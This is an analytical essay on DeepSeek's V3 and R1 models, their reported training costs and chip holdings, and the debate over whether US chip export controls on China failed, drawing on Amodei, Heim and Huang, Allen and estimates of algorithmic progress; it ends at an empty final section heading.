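# DeepSeek and US Chip Export Controls: The Case That Efficiency Is Not Parity

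## What did DeepSeek release, and which chips could it buy?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models that came close to the best American ones, and it reported a training cost of less than $6 million for the first. By then the United States had spent more than two years restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which forbid such sales or require a licence for them. These chips provide the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run their models. Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek's low figure that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) rejected that conclusion, as did a commentary by Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang for the newsletter ChinaTalk and Gregory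 Allen's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025).

### The company and its models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer Capital Management, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. Liang Wenfeng, who founded and runs DeepSeek, co-founded the fund in 2015. Such trading firms often build their own data centres and optimise them for speed, because a lead of nanoseconds can decide a trade. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100 chips from the American designer Nvidia before the controls began. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned as many at the time. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023 and paid for it without outside investors, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a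 report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

DeepSeek released V3, the first of the two models, in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its design, called mixture of experts, reduces the compute needed for each token by dividing the model into many sub-networks and sending each token through only a few. V3 learned mainly by predicting the next token in a body of text that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts at 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining, and DeepSeek followed it with a short period of further training.

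DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 starts from the pretrained V3 model and adds reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes sixteen answers to a question in mathematics or programming, and a simple program checks each against the known solution or a set of test cases. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. The model still learned to write long chains of intermediate steps, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

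R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added curated examples and further rounds of training for R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek published the weights of both R1-Zero and R1, so anyone could download and run them.

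Specialists had noticed V3 in December, but R1 drew the public's attention. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17% and it lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, as NBC DFW reported in *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The chip designer Broadcom fell by more than 19%, according to Fortune (2025). Many early commentators assumed that if a good model needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. In *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, his later testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen said he thought the attention was out of proportion to the technical achievement. He attributed part of it to R1 showing its chain of reasoning on screen, which users of free chatbots had not seen before.

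### The $5.6 million figure

The famous cost comes from one multiplication. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours of training for V3, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and assumed that the chip in question, Nvidia's H800, rents for $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, so the total comes to about 1,360 hours for each chip, or some 57 days of continuous running.

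The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates roughly 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's size, using the rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is only a consistency check. Outsiders can download V3 and verify its size, but, as Amodei points out, they cannot verify how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

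The headline figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek itself wrote in a caveat that the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Heim and Huang add that it excludes staff, data acquisition and infrastructure. It also omits the purchase price of the chips, because the calculation assumes a rental rate for hardware that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had bought. Patel and colleagues estimate total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure, plus $944 million to operate them. Those sums cover every model DeepSeek has built as well as High-Flyer's trading, so they aren't the price of V3 either, but they do indicate what it cost to build and run a company that could train V3 in two months.

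CSIS describes the $5.6 million as the cost of the final pretraining run alone, but the total also includes about 5,000 chip-hours of later training, worth $10,000 at the same rate.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's own cost only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. It reported 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000, on a cluster of 512 chips. About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero, 41,000 into R1 and 5,000 into generating training data. Patel and colleagues had suspected in January that DeepSeek was keeping quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal a larger stock of chips than its story suggested. The figure was instead small, which fits Amodei's guess that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed. However, it follows the same narrow accounting and leaves out the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using A100s.

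### The chips and the rules

Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the dispute. The H100, H800 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the A100 belongs to the generation before it.

| Chip | What it is | Sale to China, as of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip when the controls began | Illegal since October 2022 |
| H100 | The A100's successor | Never legal |
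| H800 | An H100 with the same processing power but slower connections to other chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | A later chip for China, weaker than the H100 for training but with more and faster memory, which helps in running finished models | Legal |

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule covered chips that exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. American officials expected the rule to push Chinese buyers back to the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years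 to design anything better within the limits.

Nvidia needed far less time. CSIS explains that the company builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect to below the threshold without reducing their processing power, then sold them in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, took modest re-engineering. Heim and Huang judge that it performs about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

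Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It corrected the rule in October 2023. In the intervening year Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China, though not all of that was for AI chips. The new rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion, kept the threshold for processing power, and added one for "performance density", which is processing power relative to chip area. The Bureau of Industry and Security designed the density threshold to head off future workarounds. The changes ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then offered the H20, which stayed within the new limits.

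Two later rules were meant to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. Heim and Huang considered this inconsistent because Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a chip whose main strength is its memory. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department announced the "foundry rule". A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the most important one, TSMC of Taiwan, makes Nvidia's. The rule limits advanced production to approved customers, which Allen expected to stop Chinese firms from placing orders through shell companies. It came too late to stop Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from obtaining a strategically significant number of chips that way.

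DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, according to Amodei, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally ship to China until October 2023. If DeepSeek bought the chips before then, V3 shows what a good team could do under the 2022 export rule, but it is little evidence of what one could do under the stricter rule that replaced it. The foundry rule came five days before R1's release, too late to have affected either model.

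### DeepSeek's stock of chips

DeepSeek has not published an inventory of its chips. Most writers use an estimate from Patel and colleagues, who believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with more H20s on order. CSIS cites a fuller breakdown from SemiAnalysis that also lists 30,000 H20s and, outside the Hopper total, 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share these chips, keep them in more than one place, and use them for trading, serving customers, and research. V3's 2,048 chips would be about 4% of the estimated Hopper stock.

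Others soon repeated the total without its breakdown. Heim and Huang write of a "50,000 H800 cluster". Amodei had spoken in interviews of 50,000 H100s, and corrected himself in a footnote to his essay. A stock of 50,000 H100s would all be contraband, while 50,000 H800s could all have been bought legally, and would give DeepSeek two and a half times as many chips suited to large training runs as SemiAnalysis's mixture does. By SemiAnalysis's count, most of the stock was legal when DeepSeek acquired it and about a fifth was not.

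The estimate rests on anonymous industry sources. Amodei and Allen both take it from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI) at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 chips unsubstantiated. The evidence for the A100s is stronger, because *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, described a cluster of 10,000 of them months before the controversy.

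Outsiders also could not establish which chips trained the models. DeepSeek had a motive to hide any H100s, since having them would suggest a breach of US law. But the analyst Ben Thompson, cited by CSIS, observed that many of V3's engineering tricks make sense only as ways around a slow interconnect, which is the H800's particular weakness. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but not that it used only H800s. The Virginia institute calculated in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that the reported efficiency was achievable on 2,048 H800s. It found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, but said it could not confirm the company's account. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. CTV News carried both statements in *China's DeepSeek says its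 hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, but they do not settle which chips DeepSeek used.

### The authors of the counter-argument

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and he earlier led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so a policy that keeps chips from Chinese developers handicaps a rival. He denies that this is the purpose, and he had called for stronger controls some weeks before R1 appeared, so he did not adopt the position in response to DeepSeek. His interest matters more in judging his evidence, because part of his case depends on what Anthropic's own models cost to train, and he gives only a rough range that readers cannot check.

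Heim and Huang wrote in late January. Heim, then at the policy research organisation RAND, studies compute as a tool of AI policy, and Huang had written for ChinaTalk on Beijing's plans for global AI governance. Allen's report followed on 7 March. He directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and spent three years at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His account of the 2022 rule is the most detailed of the three and the most critical of the government, but it relies heavily on unnamed officials, who have an interest in how people judge that mistake.

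All of them argue that DeepSeek's efficiency is real but does not bring China to parity with the United States in compute, because American developers can apply the same methods to many more chips. They conclude that Washington should keep the controls and close the gaps in them.

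## Was the low training cost a break from the trend?

Amodei, Allen and Heim argue that V3's low training cost should not have surprised anyone who followed the field. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability had been falling for more than a decade as algorithms became more efficient. Amodei and Allen argue that V3's cost was roughly in line with this trend, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company reached it first.

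### Amodei's three dynamics

Amodei starts from scaling laws, which he and his colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to document. Training the same kind of model with more compute smoothly improves its results across many tasks. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Better methods shift this curve. Amodei calls an improvement a 2x "compute multiplier" if it gives the result of twice the compute at the same cost, so that 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. He writes that leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated the combined effect at 1.68x a year, and he guesses that by 2025 it had reached about 4x. He credits DeepSeek with real advances of this kind. V3 managed its key-value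 cache (the stored intermediate results for text the model has already read) in a new way, and took mixture of experts further than earlier models had.

Occasionally developers also find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, but in 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning, the stage that turned V3 into R1. Spending on it was still so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and for a short time several companies could produce good reasoning models cheaply. This explains R1's low cost, while Amodei's argument about V3 depends on the falling cost curve.

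### The on-trend calculation

Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 4x a year, he expects a model as good as those two to cost 3 to 4 times less by January 2025. V3 was weaker, by a factor that he sets at 2, which means DeepSeek would have needed about twice the compute to match them. The factors multiply:

(3 to 4) × 2 = 6 to 8

A training cost up to eight times lower would therefore be normal, and he concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

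Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which is too imprecise to show whether V3 beat the trend of an eightfold fall in cost. If DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is right, Sonnet would have to have cost more than about $45 million for V3 to beat it. V3 would have been 5.4 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million, and 9 times cheaper if it cost $50 million.

The test is harder for him to meet because, by his own account, Anthropic trained Sonnet only seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3. A rate of 4x a year compounds to 2.2x over seven months and 3.2x over ten. With the same allowance for quality, V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $25–35 million, and "a few $10M's" could easily mean more than that.

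In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI compares the models by training compute instead of dollars. He puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If it is right, the tenfold difference is slightly more than Amodei's trend would explain.

Amodei also points out that Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That is a steeper fall than V3's, but this is the price customers pay to use a model. Prices also depend on profit margins and the cost of running the model, so they are a poor guide to what training should cost.

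### How fast is the trend?

The 4x rate is also a guess. The 1.68x figure apparently comes from Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers, not language models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 classifier fell 44-fold by 2019.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual source for language models, estimates from 231 models that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or 2.8x a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Ashley Lin and Heim use the same halving time in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and add that hardware doubles its performance per dollar every two years, or 1.4x a year. Multiplied together, the two rates give about 4x a year, the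 same as Amodei's guess, which also seems to include hardware. But the H800s used to train V3 were already on sale in 2023. Unless Anthropic trained Sonnet on even older chips, newer hardware explains little of DeepSeek's saving, and the fairer benchmark is the rate for algorithms alone, about 3x a year.

Later estimates spread much further apart, partly because they measure different things:

- Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of successive years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) they report a gain of 1.57x a year from 2019 to 2025. Their tests cover pretraining only and leave out synthetic data.
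- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a single benchmark, and separated the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, which is between 3x and 4x a year.
- Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about 10x a year once reinforcement learning and other later training count too. His 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x.
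- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the cheapest model to reach each existing level of capability. This is closest to what DeepSeek did, but the 60x depends on weights that the author assigned by judgement.

Whether V3 beat the trend depends on the assumed rate at which training costs fall. For each rate, the table gives the training cost of Sonnet above which V3 beat the trend, using Amodei's factor of 2 for quality and DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3.

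| Annual fall in cost | Sonnet 12 months older | Sonnet 7–10 months older |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x (Patel and Han) | $18 million | $15–16 million |
| 3x (algorithms alone) | $33 million | $21–28 million |
| 4x (Amodei) | $45 million | $25–35 million |
| 10x (Ho) | $112 million | $43–76 million |

V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend if the rate of cost decline is 3x, and behind it if the rate is 10x. No rate in this range makes V3 the hundredfold break that early commentary implied. But the claim that V3 was "on-trend at best" depends on a cost that Anthropic has not disclosed and a rate that nobody has measured well.

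Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), doubts even the 4x a year. Over seven years, that rate would come to about 16,000x. Leaving aside the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, he estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have saved perhaps 10x. He suspects double-counting. When a company adds chips, slower communication between them may reduce how much of their capacity it can use, and engineers then work to restore it. If the company counts that repair as an efficiency gain and also counts the extra chips, it has counted the same gain twice. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it.

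### Where the savings go

Allen bases this version of the trend on two Epoch AI figures. Algorithms improve 3x a year and available compute grows 4.6x a year, for a combined improvement of 13.8x a year. CSIS extends this to a 36,000-fold improvement over the four years to the end of 2028, but calls the calculation highly oversimplified. Only the 3x is relevant to whether V3 was unusually cheap to train. The 13.8x measures how quickly the leading developers advance if they use better algorithms and also buy more chips.

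Before DeepSeek released V3, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) described a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on compute. An efficiency gain changes that function for every developer. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so developers who were already ahead can build something better than before.

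On Amodei's hypothetical curve, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. If both developers adopt a 2x efficiency multiplier and spend the same amounts, their models solve 46% and 66%. Reaching 60% now costs half as much, but the 20-point gap remains. Heim and Huang apply this reasoning to DeepSeek when they write that Americans should be glad it trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

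This argument holds even if V3 beat the trend. DeepSeek published nearly all its methods, so American companies could apply them to larger clusters whether the efficiency gain was 4x or 40x. The argument would fail if only one side could use the methods or if performance had a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, an example from Pilz and colleagues, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains there only help latecomers.

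All three expect developers of general AI models to stay far from such a ceiling, and so to spend their savings on stronger models. Amodei argues that a more intelligent system is worth so much that companies spend whatever they can afford. Allen points to the history of computing, where a more than billionfold gain in efficiency led people to buy far more computers. He notes that after R1's release, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more on AI chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024.

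However, the savings do not always go into bigger training runs. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training for a smaller model.

### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

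Critics of the controls accept that efficiency matters and argue that the controls themselves encouraged it. The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) wrote that the restrictions had "the opposite effect" to the one intended. John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that "scarcity fosters innovation". He wrote that American companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers cannot get good results just by buying more chips. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the compute and the efficient methods.

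Allen concedes that the controls influenced which methods DeepSeek developed. It worked on techniques that suited the H800's slow connections because, given the chips it had, that was its most attractive line of research. But he argues that every leading laboratory, American or Chinese, was already pursuing efficiency and had a large financial incentive to do so. High-Flyer had been preoccupied with it before the controls existed. Allen also thinks the critics make the wrong comparison and should ask how far China would have got with unrestricted chips. He considers it entirely possible that China would already be ahead.

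The reply about incentives shows that the controls did not start the search for efficiency, but Villasenor argues that scarcity intensified it. Allen's comparison is the right one for judging the policy, though nobody can observe a China without controls. Amodei rejects the objection more completely than Allen does. He says DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies, so the controls were not the main reason it innovated.

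Lin and Heim point out that a shortage of compute also limits how many experiments a company can run. They argue that if having less compute produced better ideas, startups with few chips would lead the field. Heim and Huang add that DeepSeek probably needed its large A100 cluster to find its efficient methods by trial and error.

Ho sees merit in both positions. A company that trains smaller models can try riskier experiments because a failed run costs less, and he considers some of DeepSeek's methods evidence of excellent research judgement. But Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced the Transformer, modern scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as they did. These figures are company averages on one benchmark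 and may understate V3's efficiency, but they provide no evidence that scarcity had made DeepSeek unusually efficient.

### Can better algorithms replace compute?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a stronger version of the argument. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and adds that discovering them takes a great deal of compute.

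If efficiency literally multiplies compute, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival by using methods ten times as efficient. Compute decides which developer is ahead only if both use similar methods, so Anthropic's claim depends on how quickly methods spread.

The evidence from Mertens and colleagues supports Anthropic's position at the frontier but goes against it below the frontier. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold from the top model of their first period to the top model of their last. But among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest fixed score fell 50-fold, largely through better methods. V3 came close to models that were already several months old, and efficiency replaces compute most easily in this kind of catching up.

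Gundlach and colleagues tested whether efficiency is also a "function" of compute. They trained small language models, the largest with about 29 million parameters, and removed improvements one at a time. Most of these had cut the compute needed by less than 2x. Even with estimates for techniques they did not test, the total saving was less than 100x, far below the 22,000x that the Epoch AI estimate implies for 2012–2023.

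To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the total efficiency gain was about 3,360x. The move to Transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes bring larger gains to developers with more compute, and the researchers conclude that large developers have gained the most from algorithmic progress.

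This is the best experimental support for Anthropic's wording, but it reveals little about DeepSeek's position, because DeepSeek and its American rivals had all adopted both changes before V3. Gundlach and colleagues found that the post-2017 Transformer improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. They did not test mixture of experts, which is central to V3, and instead assumed a constant 2x gain based on earlier work. Ho also objects that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not check the result against published models, because too few of them covered a wide enough range of compute.

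*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Developers may have found algorithms that favour scale because they were scaling up and needed them. If so, developers who cannot scale might find methods that work well with fewer resources, which would strengthen Villasenor's objection. Patel and Han's work fits Anthropic's view better. They found that, at small scale, improved data had saved 12x between 2019 and 2025, while improved models had saved only 3.7x. They suggest that model research mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible.

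The way some companies use their compute gives some support to Anthropic's remark about discovery. According to Ho, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. He thinks a company with a tenth of a rival's compute probably cannot close the gap by inventing better methods or copying its rival's, since the rival can do both too. He does not rule it out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and he thinks distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the smaller company more than its rival.

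## How large is the compute gap, and what does it hold back?

Amodei and Heim agree that the United States has far more compute than China, but they disagree about how much the compute shortage had hampered DeepSeek by January 2025. Amodei wrote that the company was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American developers, while Heim and Huang called the compute gap the company's "primary constraint".

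### One company or two countries?

Amodei compared DeepSeek with individual US companies at one moment. He took DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips, guessed how many the major US companies had, and estimated a gap of two to three times per company. Since those chips cost about $1 billion, he thought DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from an American laboratory's. Heim and Huang compared China with the United States, focusing mainly on data centres that companies had not finished building. Chinese developers still ran clusters of tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands.

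Amodei also predicted, in a footnote, that the controls would make the gap "grow greatly" on the next generation of clusters. His two claims are consistent if the controls had barely affected DeepSeek when it trained V3. Heim and Huang come close to accepting this when they write that the controls had not yet "had time to bite".

Amodei's ratio probably understates DeepSeek's own compute gap because it treats all Hopper chips as equal. Without the reported 30,000 H20s, which are poor at training, DeepSeek had 20,000 Hopper chips. Amodei's example of an American cluster was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which CSIS put at 200,000 H100s after an upgrade in early 2025. On those figures, xAI had about ten times as many chips suited to large training runs. DeepSeek was also sharing its chips with High-Flyer.

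Liang's statements from July 2024 support both sides. He told the Chinese outlet Waves that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in ChinaTalk's translation. But in the Chinese text of the interview, he also said that any employee could use the training cluster's chips without approval or an upper limit. This suggests that DeepSeek had enough chips for everyday experiments, even if it lacked enough for a much larger model.

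### What Liang meant by "four times"

Heim and Huang also cite this interview when they write that DeepSeek's leadership acknowledged a "4x compute disadvantage". Allen, apparently referring to the same remark, reports Liang as saying that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. Allen attributes this to training on H800s instead of H100s.

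Liang was answering a question about model design. He had just said that the structure of Llama, the open model that most Chinese companies copied, was two generations behind the best foreign work, and the interviewer asked where the difference came from. Liang estimated that China's best models were behind the world's best by a factor of two in "model structure and training dynamics" and by another factor of two in data efficiency:

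2 (structure and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times the compute for the same result

Liang did not mention chips in this answer, in either language, so the text does not support Allen's reading. Heim and Huang reproduce the arithmetic correctly, but their label is misleading because Liang was estimating how much extra compute Chinese methods needed, not how much compute Chinese companies had. The two problems multiply, so a developer with a third of its rival's chips and methods that need four times the compute is in effect twelve times behind.

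The remark also came five months before V3, and Liang added that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps. V3's low training cost suggests that it largely succeeded, so the fourfold figure is a poor guide to DeepSeek's position in 2025. But the remark counts against the argument that scarcity leads to efficiency, because after 21 months of controls, the head of one of China's most efficient developers still thought Chinese methods were less efficient than the best foreign ones.

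### How a chip shortage takes effect

Heim and Huang expect the controls to work slowly. They date the first real restriction on chips to October 2023, and a sales ban doesn't affect chips a company has already installed. The shortage begins when the company needs to replace or expand its cluster. If training the next generation of models takes 100,000 chips, a developer with a few tens of thousands of older chips cannot build those models at the same pace.

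Heim and Huang also argue that controls can restrict a whole industry more easily than a single training run. Training V3 took only 2,048 chips, and export rules are unlikely to stop a determined company from getting that many. Serving millions of users takes far more. They write that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment, or running finished models, and did so even before reasoning models increased the compute needed for each answer.

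Suppose a company has 50,000 chips and uses 35,000 to serve its users, leaving 15,000 for experiments and training. With 40,000 chips and the same users, it would have only 5,000 left. That 20% cut would reduce its research capacity by two-thirds, unless it turned users away.

Deployment compute also helps build the next model. A developer can have a reasoning model write many solutions, keep the good ones, and train a new model on them. R1's training already depended on this kind of work, since the model learned from its own answers. Companies with more deployment compute can therefore produce more training data as well as serve more customers.

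Research into efficiency needs chips too, because most experiments fail. Liang apparently told investors in May 2026 that the talent gap between China and the United States comes from having too little compute for experiments, according to the summary published with Huxiu's transcript of the meeting (2026). But he also saw some benefit in scarcity. According to Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026), in *National Business Daily*, he said that lower costs let DeepSeek train a larger model on the same limited compute, and that big companies do not necessarily think this way.

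### Outages and limits on users

DeepSeek's popularity in early 2025 tested the argument about deployment almost at once. DeepSeek had widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen considers a lack of computing capacity far more likely. He infers from the timing that DeepSeek reopened registration after buying or renting more. Such shortages also occurred in the US, where OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it did not have enough chips.

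The evidence from November 2026 is more direct, because DeepSeek told users that it had "insufficient computing power", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). The company cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations inactive for more than seven days. Some users reached their daily limit in less than two hours. 21st Century Business Herald (2026) called these the first limits on free users since DeepSeek's founding, though it noted that the company had restricted rapid repeat requests and some file uploads in May.

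Demand for DeepSeek's models had grown very quickly. A report on China National Radio's website (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, processed 15.8 trillion tokens there in the week of 14 September and 59.2 trillion in the week of 9 November, more than any other model. DeepSeek also had at least five partial outages or other service failures from the start of October, including a five-hour one on 15 October.

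DeepSeek's limits on free users are hard to explain without a real shortage of compute. In November it had no subscription to sell, so it was turning away people who said they would gladly pay. A company might also limit free users because they bring in no money. The limits did not apply to software developers who pay by usage, and people who examined the code of DeepSeek's website found hints of a future subscription. DeepSeek's case also shows that a company short of compute can still have the most heavily used model on a large international platform.

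### DeepSeek's compute in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026. Minutes and a transcript circulated in July. Zhang Yushuo, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. Huxiu warned that the transcript was made by software and might contain wrong numbers, but an institution that invested in DeepSeek told National Business Daily that the content was genuine. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended a later fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by coverage of his comments.

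According to the minutes, DeepSeek had compute equal to about 20,000 H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months, and matched leading US companies' results closely with about a twentieth of their compute. Liang said the largest models in the world used roughly 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for models in China. To train a model that size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which are far more powerful than any Hopper chip, and it would need more compute for research. He said DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) it had just raised.

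These numbers are hard to reconcile with the estimate that Amodei used. If DeepSeek already had 20,000 H100s and H800s in January 2025, those alone would account for the total, leaving none of it for the new deliveries. Either SemiAnalysis's estimate was too high, or many of the chips belonged in practice to High-Flyer, or Liang was leaving some out. He was raising money to buy compute, which gave him a reason to stress how little he had. If he was right, DeepSeek was much more constrained in 2025 than Amodei believed, and Heim and Huang described its position better.

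The available ratios measure different things:

| What is compared | When | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A major US company's chips and DeepSeek's reported Hoppers (Amodei) | January 2025 | 2–3x |
| xAI's largest cluster and DeepSeek's reported H100s and H800s (figures in CSIS) | Early 2025 | 10x |
| Leading US companies' compute and DeepSeek's (leaked minutes) | May 2026 | About 20x |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output for the year (analysis cited by Anthropic) | 2026 | 25x |

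The first three are gaps per company and the last is a gap in yearly production, so they do not form a series. They are all consistent with Amodei's prediction that the gap would grow. Each country's total is harder to establish, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres, which do not appear in ordinary sales figures for China. By any of these measures, China did not have parity in compute in 2026.

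### How far behind are the models?

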